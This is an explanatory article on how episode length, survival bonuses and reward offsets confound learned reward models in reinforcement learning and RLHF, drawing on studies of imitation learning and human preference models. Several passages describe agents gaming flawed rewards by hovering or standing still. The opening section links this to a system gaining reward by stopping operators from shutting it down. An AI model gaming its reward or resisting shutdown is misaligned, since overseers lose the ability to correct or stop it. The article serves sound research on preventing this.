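# Episode length and survival as hidden confounders in learned reward models

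## Rewards, episodes and learned reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers can write the scoring rule by hand for a board game, but usually not for clearing a table or answering a medical question. For those tasks, they fit a function, called a learned reward model, to demonstrations or human judgements and use its output as the score. Ideally, the score reflects what the people who supplied the data cared about, but it can also reflect something that was only correlated with it in the data, such as how long each attempt lasted.

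Suppose a robot arm has to touch a block. Its learned reward is positive whenever it moves like a human demonstrator, and the attempt ends on contact, so touching the block stops the reward. The arm can keep collecting reward by hovering just short of the block, so training pushes it toward hovering. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described this mechanism and reported that a simulated arm with such a reward failed to learn its task at all. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reported that, in some runs, a simulated spacecraft hovered at its landing site without landing. AI safety researchers are interested in such cases because a system that gains reward by prolonging its run could, under further assumptions, also gain by preventing its operators from stopping it.

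### Agent, reward and return

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and a good policy switches the heater on below 70 °F and off otherwise. An untrained thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, but over many rounds it settles on the good policy because that policy yields more reward.

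One run of the agent in its task, from a start state to an end, is an *episode*. Training aims at the total reward over the run and not at the reward of any single step. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write this total, the *return* from step t onward, as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further away they are. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original size, and with γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run has no end. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy.

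Since the return is a sum of rewards, an agent can raise it by getting more reward per step or by taking more steps. It can take more steps only in a *variable-horizon task*, where its behaviour can change how long the episode lasts. In such a task, even adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behaviour is best.

### How an episode ends

*Termination* occurs when the agent reaches a state, usually success or failure, that ends the task. *Truncation* is a cut-off, typically a time limit, that interrupts a task that could have continued. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with a car race in *Gymnasium*, a paper on a standard software toolkit for reinforcement learning. If the race terminates after the last lap, the agent loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash can happen. If the race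 is truncated at that point instead, the agent learns to drive as though more laps were coming, which is slightly slower but safer.

Researchers fit a finite episode into the infinite sum above by having the agent enter an *absorbing state* at termination. The agent never leaves this state and receives zero reward there, so all later terms are zero. After truncation, the learning algorithm instead adds the discounted estimated value of the final state. Suppose the last step brings a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in a state with an estimated value of 80. With γ = 0.99, the algorithm estimates the return from that step as 1 if the episode terminated, and as 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2 if a time limit truncated it.

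Treating a training time limit as the real end of an episode harms learning, and Pardo and colleagues called it a common mistake. They tested the correct handling on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, their agent could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. When a time limit is part of the task, they recommend including the remaining time in the agent's input. A Hopper agent with that information learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, which they call a "photo finish".

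By convention, the absorbing state has a reward of zero. This makes ending the episode the worst outcome for the agent's return when all rewards before the end are positive, and the best when they are all negative. A designer who writes a reward by hand can choose the other values with that zero in mind, but usually nobody does this for a learned reward. As Kostrikov and colleagues point out, many algorithms assign the zero implicitly, while the rewards before the end come from a fitted function.

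### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would score well. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) explain in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that early methods were slow because each candidate reward required its own round of reinforcement learning.

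Adversarial methods train the reward and the policy at the same time. The best known is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. A classifier takes state-action pairs from the expert and the learner and outputs D, the probability that a pair came from the expert. The more a pair looks like the expert's, the more reward the learner receives. As the learner improves, the classifier has to pick up subtler differences, which in turn changes the learner's reward. The method needs few demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues report that as few as 200 recorded transitions from four expert runs are enough on most of a standard set of simulated control tasks, although the learner may then need up to 25 million steps of its own practice.

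The classifier's probability, D, must be converted into a reward, and the choice of formula determines the reward's sign. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative. It gives about 2.30 for a pair with D = 0.9, about 0.69 when the classifier is undecided (D = 0.5), and close to zero for a pair that the classifier confidently attributes to the learner. Another common formula, log D, is never positive, so with the same demonstrations it gives the undecided pair about −0.69. Neither reward has to match the expert's true reward. Jena and colleagues stress that GAIL tries to reproduce how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there, and does not aim to recover that true reward.

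Robotics researchers have since moved to much larger reward models, many of which estimate how far a task has progressed. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys models that estimate progress from a single image, a video or a comparison of two attempts. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. After adapting it to a new task with a single demonstration, they used its output to raise a robot policy's success rate from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of robot time. They also warn that if progress scores are used naively as rewards, the agent may collect high scores at intermediate steps instead of completing the task, a problem similar to that of the hovering arm.

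### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to judge than to demonstrate. A person looks at two short stretches of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each option a score r and sets the probability that a person picks A over B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

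The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged because the predictions depend only on the difference.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. This value is small when P is high and grows without limit as P falls toward zero. The procedure then changes the reward model to lower the sum of these values over all choices.

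For a robot or a game-playing agent, r(A) is normally the sum of the rewards for each step in stretch A. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this assumption in nearly all the recent work they reviewed, and they dispute that people judge this way. In their own set-up, the two stretches have equal length and an agent receives zero reward after a terminal state. For a text, r(A) is usually one score for the whole answer.

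### Reward models for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the comparison method to chatbots. Lambert describes the recipe that became standard around the release of ChatGPT, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the main example. Developers take a language model trained to predict text from the web and fine-tune it on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They then collect human comparisons between answers to tens of thousands of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT) and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes answers to another batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that score higher.

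In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer is the action, although the model produces it one *token* (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Each prompt and its answer form a complete episode with one reward, and developers usually set γ to 1, so rewards are not discounted. A 2,000-word answer and a 200-word answer therefore receive one score each, whereas the hovering arm collects reward at every step. The longer answer earns more reward only if the reward model scores it higher.

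The training objective has a further term. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint tends to find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

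KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For a given prompt, it is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability of giving the answer divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree completely. The developer chooses the weight β (beta). A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how freely it can pursue reward, including reward that comes from flaws in the reward model.

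By 2026 this recipe had become one part of a longer process. Developers now also train on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and they have built several recent models by combining specialist versions. They still use learned reward models alongside these methods. For example, the final stage of the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, uses both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences. Developers can also treat a conversation of many turns as a longer episode, in which case the number of steps matters again.

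### Length and survival as confounders

A *confounder* is a feature that varies with what someone meant to measure, so a model can learn it instead. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. A model that predicts reading ability from shoe size will be fairly accurate, but giving a child bigger shoes won't improve their reading. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score, including behaviour that raises only the confounder, so it can break the correlation that made the reward model look accurate.

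Episode length is a confounder wherever the end of the episode depends on how well the agent does. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the episode ends when the pole falls, so better agents have longer episodes. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so better agents have shorter ones. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and comparisons, a learner can solve either task by getting only the sign of the reward right. Survival, meaning avoiding whatever ends the episode, is a confounder in tasks like Hopper, where the episode stops when the robot falls into a bad pose. An expert's demonstrations show the robot both hopping well and staying up, but a robot can also stay up by standing still. Pardo and colleagues used a hand-written reward that included a bonus for staying alive,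 and saw some of their agents stay in place and collect the bonus. With text, thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so a reward model can learn to reward length from comparisons in which the judges were choosing thoroughness.

These confounders enter learned rewards in different ways. *Survival bias* is a learned reward's tendency to favour longer episodes regardless of what the agent does. In learning from demonstrations, it typically comes from a formula that can only produce positive rewards. The opposite tendency, to favour ending early, is *termination bias*. A *reward offset* is a constant added to the reward of every step before termination, and comparisons between stretches of equal length cannot determine its size. *Length bias* is a reward model's tendency to score a text by its length when the quality stays the same. It affects the single score given to the whole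 answer, so it can occur without summing rewards over steps.

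## How adding a constant to the reward changes the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues describe a grid world, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time, where every step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends at a goal square. An agent five steps from the goal gets a return of −5 if it walks straight there and −50 if it takes 50 steps. If a designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, each step gives +1 and the two returns become +5 and +50. The agent now gets the highest return by staying away from the goal for as long as it can.

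The added 2 is a reward offset. It is the same for every square and direction, but the agent collects it more often in a longer episode.

### The offset as a fee for ending

Let c be the offset and T the number of steps in the episode. Without discounting, the offset adds cT to the return. With a discount factor γ below 1, it adds

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

This can be split into two parts:

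c/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × c/(1 − γ).

The term before the minus sign is the same for every episode, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The rest is a single deduction of c/(1 − γ) when the episode ends, discounted over the T steps before it. A positive offset therefore has exactly the same effect on behaviour as a penalty for ending the episode, and a negative offset acts as a bonus for ending it.

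At γ = 0.99, the termination penalty is 100 times as large as the constant added to the reward, and at γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 times as large. The agent receives it whenever the learning algorithm treats an event as a termination, whether the agent succeeded, failed or was switched off by an operator. Because of discounting, the agent can reduce the penalty by delaying termination.

### Finishing now or waiting

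Suppose an agent can finish its task at any time for a reward of G, which includes any offset on the final step. Alternatively, it can wait one step, collect c, and finish then. Finishing now is worth G and waiting is worth c + γG, so finishing now is better only if

c < (1 − γ)G.

With γ = 0.99 and G = 10, the threshold is 0.1. The agent loses this much by receiving the final reward one step later, so an offset of only 1% of that reward cancels the incentive to finish.

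An agent that gains by waiting once gains by waiting again, because it faces the same choice at the next step. If it waits n steps and then finishes, its return is

c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × [G − c/(1 − γ)].

The square bracket contains the final reward minus the fee. If it is positive, the agent should finish at once, and if it is negative, the agent should never finish. For γ = 0.99 and G = 10:

| Offset per step | Fee for ending | Final reward minus fee | Best behaviour |
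| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | −10 (a bonus) | 20 | Finish at once |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | Finish at once |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | All waiting times are equally good |
| 0.2 | 20 | −10 | Never finish |

An offset of 0.05 halves the gain from finishing but does not change the best behaviour. Many offsets are harmless in this way, depending on the other rewards and on γ. The threshold falls as γ rises, reaching 0.01 at γ = 0.999, and at γ = 1 any positive offset makes it better to wait for a time limit than to finish. Pardo and colleagues saw agents trained with γ = 1 stand in place to collect a bonus for staying alive.

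Offsets can also change which ending the agent chooses. Suppose that, without discounting, a goal 5 steps away gives a reward of 10, a goal 50 steps away gives 12, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The near goal is better, with a return of 9.5 against 7. An offset of 0.1 per step cancels the penalty and makes the far goal better, with a return of 12 against 10. A negative offset can make failure the better choice. If a robot receives −0.1 per step while it is upright, never falling gives a return of −10 at γ = 0.99, so it does better to fall immediately for a penalty of 5.

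### When the offset makes no difference

Adding a constant c to the reward at each step can change which behaviour is best only if the behaviours lead to episodes of different lengths. If all episodes last the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to each episode's return. If the task never ends, every behaviour gains c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

The offset is also harmless if the agent keeps receiving it after termination. Kostrikov and colleagues give the return from the last step as the reward for that step plus γ/(1 − γ) times the reward per step in the absorbing state. If the absorbing state's reward is c instead of zero, the offset adds c/(1 − γ) to the return regardless of episode length, so ending the episode early loses none of it. The distortion therefore comes from raising the rewards before termination while leaving the reward afterwards at zero.

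An offset can make the best behaviour harder to learn even where it leaves that behaviour unchanged. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that never end and found that standard discounted methods performed much worse after they shifted all rewards by a constant. At γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 raises the value of every state by 100, and the algorithm has to learn this large shared amount as well as the small differences that matter for choosing actions. Subtracting the average reward fixed this. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) warns that such shifts are suitable only for tasks that never end, since they change the problem in episodic tasks.

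### Rescaling and potential-based shaping

Rescaling a reward looks similar to adding an offset, but *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying the reward by a positive constant never affects which policies are best. In the grid world, a penalty of 3 per step gives the same best routes as a penalty of 1. The absorbing state's reward stays at zero, so positive rewards before the end stay above it and negative ones stay below it. This guarantee applies only to rescaling the whole reward. If the reward is the sum of a task reward and a bonus, doubling only the bonus changes the balance between them, which can change which policies are best.

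The other is *potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a way to give a learner hints without changing what it should finally do. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, for example a higher number the closer the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

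γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step takes back the potential that the step before it added, so nearly everything cancels over an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives what remains after N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, but it remains in an episode that ends, where the agent's actions determine the final state and when it is reached.

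Grześ shows the consequence with an agent that chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and the second has a reward of 100, so the second is better. The designer then assigns a potential of 1,000 to the first, 10 to the second, and 0 to the state before them. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the agent wrongly chooses the first. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

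The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the last state's potential is otherwise never subtracted, because no step follows it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the extra reward for the final move to zero, but that fails because a misleading difference in potential can occur one move earlier. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and that a potential of zero in absorbing states is the standard way to ensure this.

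With γ below 1, a constant offset c is the special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), which makes the extra reward for each move exactly c. This is another way to see why offsets are harmless in tasks that never end. In an episode that ends after N moves, the leftover term is −γᴺ × c/(1 − γ), the same penalty as before. Setting the final potential to zero would remove the penalty, but the extra reward on the last move would then have to be c/(1 − γ). For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10 on the last move and 0.1 on every other. A plain offset adds only 0.1 on the last move, so the shaping guarantee does not cover it in episodes that end.

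### Offsets that nobody chose

Several common parts of the training process add a constant to a learned reward, usually without the designer deciding to add one. The last layer of a neural network usually computes a weighted sum and adds a constant to it. In a reward model, comparisons between stretches of equal length don't determine that constant, so it depends on the network's initial weights and other details of training. If the designer limits the output to between 0 and 1 to keep rewards bounded, every step receives a positive reward.

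Reward normalisation can also introduce an offset. A training program may subtract the running average of the rewards and divide by their standard deviation to keep the numbers in a convenient range. The offset comes from the subtraction, since the division only rescales the rewards. In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, subtracting the average of −1 leaves zero for every step, so the agent no longer has any reason to hurry. In a task with positive rewards, such as walking, the subtraction makes the reward for every below-average step negative, and the agent can avoid these negative rewards by ending the episode early.

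Exploration bonuses have a similar effect. *Soft actor-critic*, a widely used learning algorithm, encourages the agent to keep trying different actions by adding a bonus at each step in proportion to the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, point out that the agent receives this bonus only until the episode ends. They call the resulting distortion "reward inflation". The bonus varies from state to state, but its average acts like a constant added to the reward at each step.

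They demonstrated this on a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left, loses 0.05 reward per step, and ends the episode by reaching the right end. At each step it picks a number between −1 and 1 and moves right only if the number is at least 0.8. At the start of training, when its choices are nearly random, the bonus is about 0.14 per step. After the penalty, each step brings about +0.09, while ending the episode brings nothing. With the bonus's weight fixed, the agent made hardly any progress. When the algorithm could lower the weight during training, the agent eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more practice.

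Yu and colleagues then tested two corrections. One subtracted the bonus's running average. The other left the bonus out of the estimated return and encouraged randomness only when updating the policy. Both corrected algorithms learned the task well. In a variant where reaching the right end did not terminate the episode, the standard algorithm did as well as the corrected ones, as the derivation predicts for a task without termination.

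The same problem appeared in a more realistic task. A simulated two-legged robot earns 300 for crossing the terrain and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million training steps, the robot trained with standard soft actor-critic began doing the splits and staying on the ground, which prolonged its episodes to the limit of 1,600 steps. By two million steps the entropy bonus was very small, but the robot had still not fully recovered. When actions are continuous, entropy can also be negative, for instance if the range of actions is small, and the agent then tends to end the episode too soon.

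However, on three other walking and hopping robots whose episodes end when they get into a bad position, the standard and corrected algorithms learned about equally well. The rewards in those tasks already favour staying up, which may be why an additional positive offset changed little. Entropy bonuses can also do harm in tasks without termination. In two such tasks, both using robot arms, the standard algorithm did much worse than the version without the bonus. Yu and colleagues suggest that the bonus's changing average made values harder to learn, or that the bonus distracted the agent from the task.

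### Alive bonuses in simulated walking

Designers of simulated walking robots often add a constant reward for each time step the robot stays upright. Their rewards also tend to include penalties, for example for energy use, and an untrained robot that earns mostly penalties does best by falling at once, because that ends the episode. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a constant survival reward when training three humanoid robots to walk, to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

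The size of the bonus affects what the agent learns. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on a simulated two-legged walker, and scored the trained policies without the bonus to make the results comparable. A bonus of 1 worked by far the best. Without a bonus, discovering a basic walking gait was too difficult for the agent. With a bonus of 5, the agent exploited the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward.

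An alive bonus can also mislead training without changing which behaviour is best. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained simulated robots by making small random changes to a policy and moving toward the changes that scored better. Their humanoid could earn a reward of about 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps, and the alive bonus led the search to policies that did this. Walking earned much more, and their best humanoid policies averaged over 11,500. But a robot that has learned to stand risks falling when it first tries to walk, and each early fall loses it the bonus for all the remaining steps.

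### Drift penalties in language models

In language model training, the penalty for drifting from the reference model works in the opposite direction. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm in the KL divergence is a sum with one term per token, and developers can apply the penalty token by token. Although a single term can be negative, the average over the tokens the policy might write at that point is always zero or positive.

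For a policy that has drifted, longer answers receive a larger total penalty on average. Suppose the average divergence is 0.02 per token and the penalty's weight β is 0.05. Each token then adds 0.001 to the penalty, so the total is 0.2 for an answer of 200 tokens and 2 for an answer of 2,000 tokens. The longer answer needs a reward score 1.8 higher to make up the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer an answer with that lead about 86% of the time.

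The penalty differs from a true constant because it depends on how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. A policy that matches the reference model incurs no penalty, however long its answers are. If it learned to stop sooner, that would count as drift and add to the penalty. If the reward model gave every answer the same score, the best policy would be the reference model itself, with the same answer lengths. The penalty therefore restrains a shift toward longer answers, but it does not by itself favour answers shorter than the reference model's.

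## What human comparisons can and cannot reveal about the constant

Whether people's comparisons correct a wrong constant in a learned reward model depends on how long the compared stretches of behaviour are and on how people judge them. The comparisons might correct it because people who want a task finished will prefer behaviour that finishes it.

### Segments of equal length

Researchers call the short stretches that people compare *segments*, and the sum of the rewards along a segment its *partial return*. The standard partial-return model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these sums. With R(A) and R(B) as the partial returns of two segments of L steps each, the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A is

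log-odds = R(A) − R(B).

If every step's reward rises by c, each sum rises by cL:

[R(A) + cL] − [R(B) + cL] = R(A) − R(B).

The constant cancels. With discounting, both sides gain c(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) instead, which also cancels.

In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, suppose segment A has three ordinary moves and segment B has three moves that include a roadblock with an extra penalty of 2. Their partial returns are −3 and −5, so the model predicts that 88% of people pick A. Adding 2 to every step changes the returns to +3 and +1, and the prediction is still 88%. But the agent goes to the goal under the first reward and stays away from it under the second.

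Knox and colleagues call a model of human choice *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons that follow it, covering every possible pair of segments, are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the partial-return model is not identifiable in variable-horizon tasks. Every value of c fits the data equally well, so more comparisons or more careful raters do not help. They also show that comparisons of one-step segments contain no information about the discount factor γ, which together with c determines the penalty for ending an episode.

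Other parts of training, such as the normalisation and output limits described earlier or a penalty on large weights in the model, then determine the constant. Knox and colleagues object that the papers using these methods do not discuss what the methods assume about people's wishes.

### Segments of unequal length

If A has m steps and B has n, the constant no longer cancels:

log-odds = R(A) − R(B) + c(m − n).

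The comparisons now contain evidence about c, which is the weight on the difference in length. But a person may also prefer longer segments for reasons unrelated to the task, perhaps because they show more of the behaviour or look like more effort. If this preference adds λ to the log-odds for each extra step, it enters the formula in the same place as c. When the true reward contains a constant c₀ per step, the fitted constant will therefore be c₀ + λ, and no number of comparisons can separate c₀ from λ.

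Suppose the true reward is −0.1 per step, but people favor longer segments as if each step added another 0.15. If two segments of 20 and 10 steps are otherwise equal, 27% of people would pick the longer one based on the true reward alone, but 62% pick it with the added preference for length. The reward model therefore learns +0.05 per step, which has the wrong sign. At γ = 0.99, the true per-step reward amounts to a bonus of 10 for ending the episode, while the learned one amounts to a penalty of 5.

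Under the partial-return model, then, equal lengths leave the offset undetermined, and unequal lengths make length a confounder.

### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour, rather than by its partial return. They compare a car speeding toward a brick wall that it has not yet hit with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its segment, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

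Let V\*(s) be the return from state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) the return from taking action a in that state and following the best policy afterwards. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and the model predicts

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))].

If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the sum simplifies to

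regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

In the grid world, two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between them. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The steps toward the goal have a regret of 0, and the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer them.

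Under the regret model, human comparisons can reveal a constant added to every reward, because V\* and Q\* include rewards from the rest of the episode and so depend on its length. Suppose an agent can finish its task for a reward of 10 or wait for a reward of 0, with γ = 0.99, and people compare a one-step segment of each. Waiting once lowers the return by 0.1, so the regret model predicts that about 52% prefer finishing. If 0.2 is added to every reward, waiting forever is worth 20 and finishing is worth 10.2. Finishing now has a regret of 9.8, and the predicted share who prefer it drops below 0.01%. The partial-return model predicts more than 99.99% in both cases. In a task that never ends, the constant raises V\* and Q\* equally, so it changes neither regret nor the best behaviour.

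Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable in general. With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting reward must reproduce every choice probability, and therefore the ranking of all segments by regret. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are best actions, so the segments with the lowest regret show which actions are best in each state, and so determine the best policies. The proof also covers people who choose without any randomness. It guarantees a reward with the right best policies, but that reward's values may differ from the true reward's.

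### How people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues built a game to find out which model describes people better. In the game, a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Each move gives −1, or −2 on brick, and squares can hold coins worth 1 or roadblocks worth −1. The researchers recruited 143 people online, taught them the rules with rewards expressed in dollars, and asked them to compare three-step segments. They excluded 58 people who scored poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at some point preferred hitting a sheep. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 choices.

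Knox and colleagues scored each model with the −log P measure used in reward-model training, averaged over choices held back from fitting.

| Model of choice | Test loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

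Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but most of the variation in those choices remains unexplained. In the model with free weights, people gave the value of the end state almost as much weight as the partial return, as in the regret model, but gave the value of the start state only about half as much.

Some of the researchers' choices could affect the size of the gap between the models. They deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. They also discarded 93 people, keeping those who understood the task well, as the regret model requires. However, they designed the game so that bad behaviour would be easy to spot but the best route hard to find, which works against the regret model.

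### Adding time after the end

The choice of model mattered far more once an agent used the learned reward. Knox and colleagues scored policies on a scale where a policy that moves at random gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. With the 1,437 choices from the first stage of data collection, the regret model led to a score of 0.999 and the partial-return model led to −12.7.

In those first comparisons, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before termination, so the penalty per move could not be inferred from the choices. The researchers therefore collected a second batch, using segments that ended at the destination or a sheep. They made copies that reached the same ending one or two steps sooner and filled the remaining steps with time in the absorbing state, where they fixed the learned reward at zero. Both segments still last three steps, but under the formula above,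 a person might be comparing three moves with one, for example.

With these pairs in the data, the partial-return model also produced near-optimal policies with large training sets, though the regret model did so more often with small ones. When the researchers removed only the early-ending pairs from the second batch, the scores were again −12.7 and 0.999.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, encountered the same problem in a later version of the game. They generated segments from random actions, and the partial-return model often failed to learn a good reward from them, even when people had been trained to judge by partial return. Adding 50 pairs in which one segment reached the destination early and the other did not end made near-optimal policies more common at every training set size. They computed the answers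 to these pairs from the true reward, so the result shows that such pairs contain the missing information, but not that people would answer them correctly.

Knox and colleagues describe the method as a stopgap. It adds knowledge about the task that the comparisons do not contain, and it assumes that people value the time after an ending at zero. They may not, for example if finishing frees the agent for other useful work. People would then favour early endings for a reason outside the task, the fitted constant would reflect this preference, and the learned reward would lead the agent to end episodes too readily.

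### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most designers fit the partial-return model regardless of how people judge. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what the reward model learns if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both compare two sums over steps, so fitting the partial-return model to these judgments produces the negative of each step's regret instead of its reward. This quantity, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the action's *advantage*, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

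Mistaking exact advantages for rewards does no harm. No policy can collect a total above zero, and a policy that always takes a best action collects exactly zero, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward. An agent that follows one of them gains nothing by making its episode longer or shorter. Learning is also faster, because the immediate reward shows which action is best. Using advantages as rewards is potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential.

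Learned advantages fit comparisons of equal-length segments just as well if they are all off by the same constant. The agent's behaviour then depends on *loops*, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In the grid world, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so stepping away and back is a loop that totals −2. Adding a constant c to each step changes the total to −2 + 2c, which is positive if c is above 1. Without discounting, the agent can then collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop, so it never goes to the goal.

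The opposite error matters in tasks where the best behaviour is to continue forever. The true advantages along the best loop in such a task sum to exactly zero, so any negative constant makes every loop lose reward, and the agent does best by ending the episode. Discounting weakens both effects.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated people who judged by regret. They compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total and whether the best policy ends the episode together correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

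The simplest remedy is to act on the advantages directly. The agent then compares actions within one state, so adding a constant to all their advantages does not change its choice. Alternatively, the designer can subtract the highest learned advantage in each state, so that the best action scores zero. This removed the difference between the two agents in all 90 grid worlds. Knox and colleagues advise against this subtraction in practice because it could change which policies are best if people had judged by partial return.

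Their third option, adding segments that continue in the absorbing state, does not commit the designer to either model. It moved the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, but not to zero. They warn that even with this correction, an "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced."

Chatbot training largely avoids the problem as long as developers treat each answer as a complete episode with one score, because adding the same constant to every score does not change which answer is best. Knox and colleagues suggest that these scores may be better understood as advantages. That would explain why choosing the highest-scoring answer works without considering later turns, but it would also mean that adding up the scores over conversations of varying length is unsafe.

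### Objections to the regret model

A person judging by regret has to recognise the best behaviour, or at least know how far a segment falls short of it. In *SP3O* (2026), a paper on training policies directly from comparisons, Assmus, Zhang and Ying object that people in a complicated environment may know neither the best policy nor all the consequences of each action. They assume instead that people add up the rewards in a segment and then estimate how the policy they are watching would continue. Someone who sees a robot moving toward its goal can make that estimate without knowing the best route.

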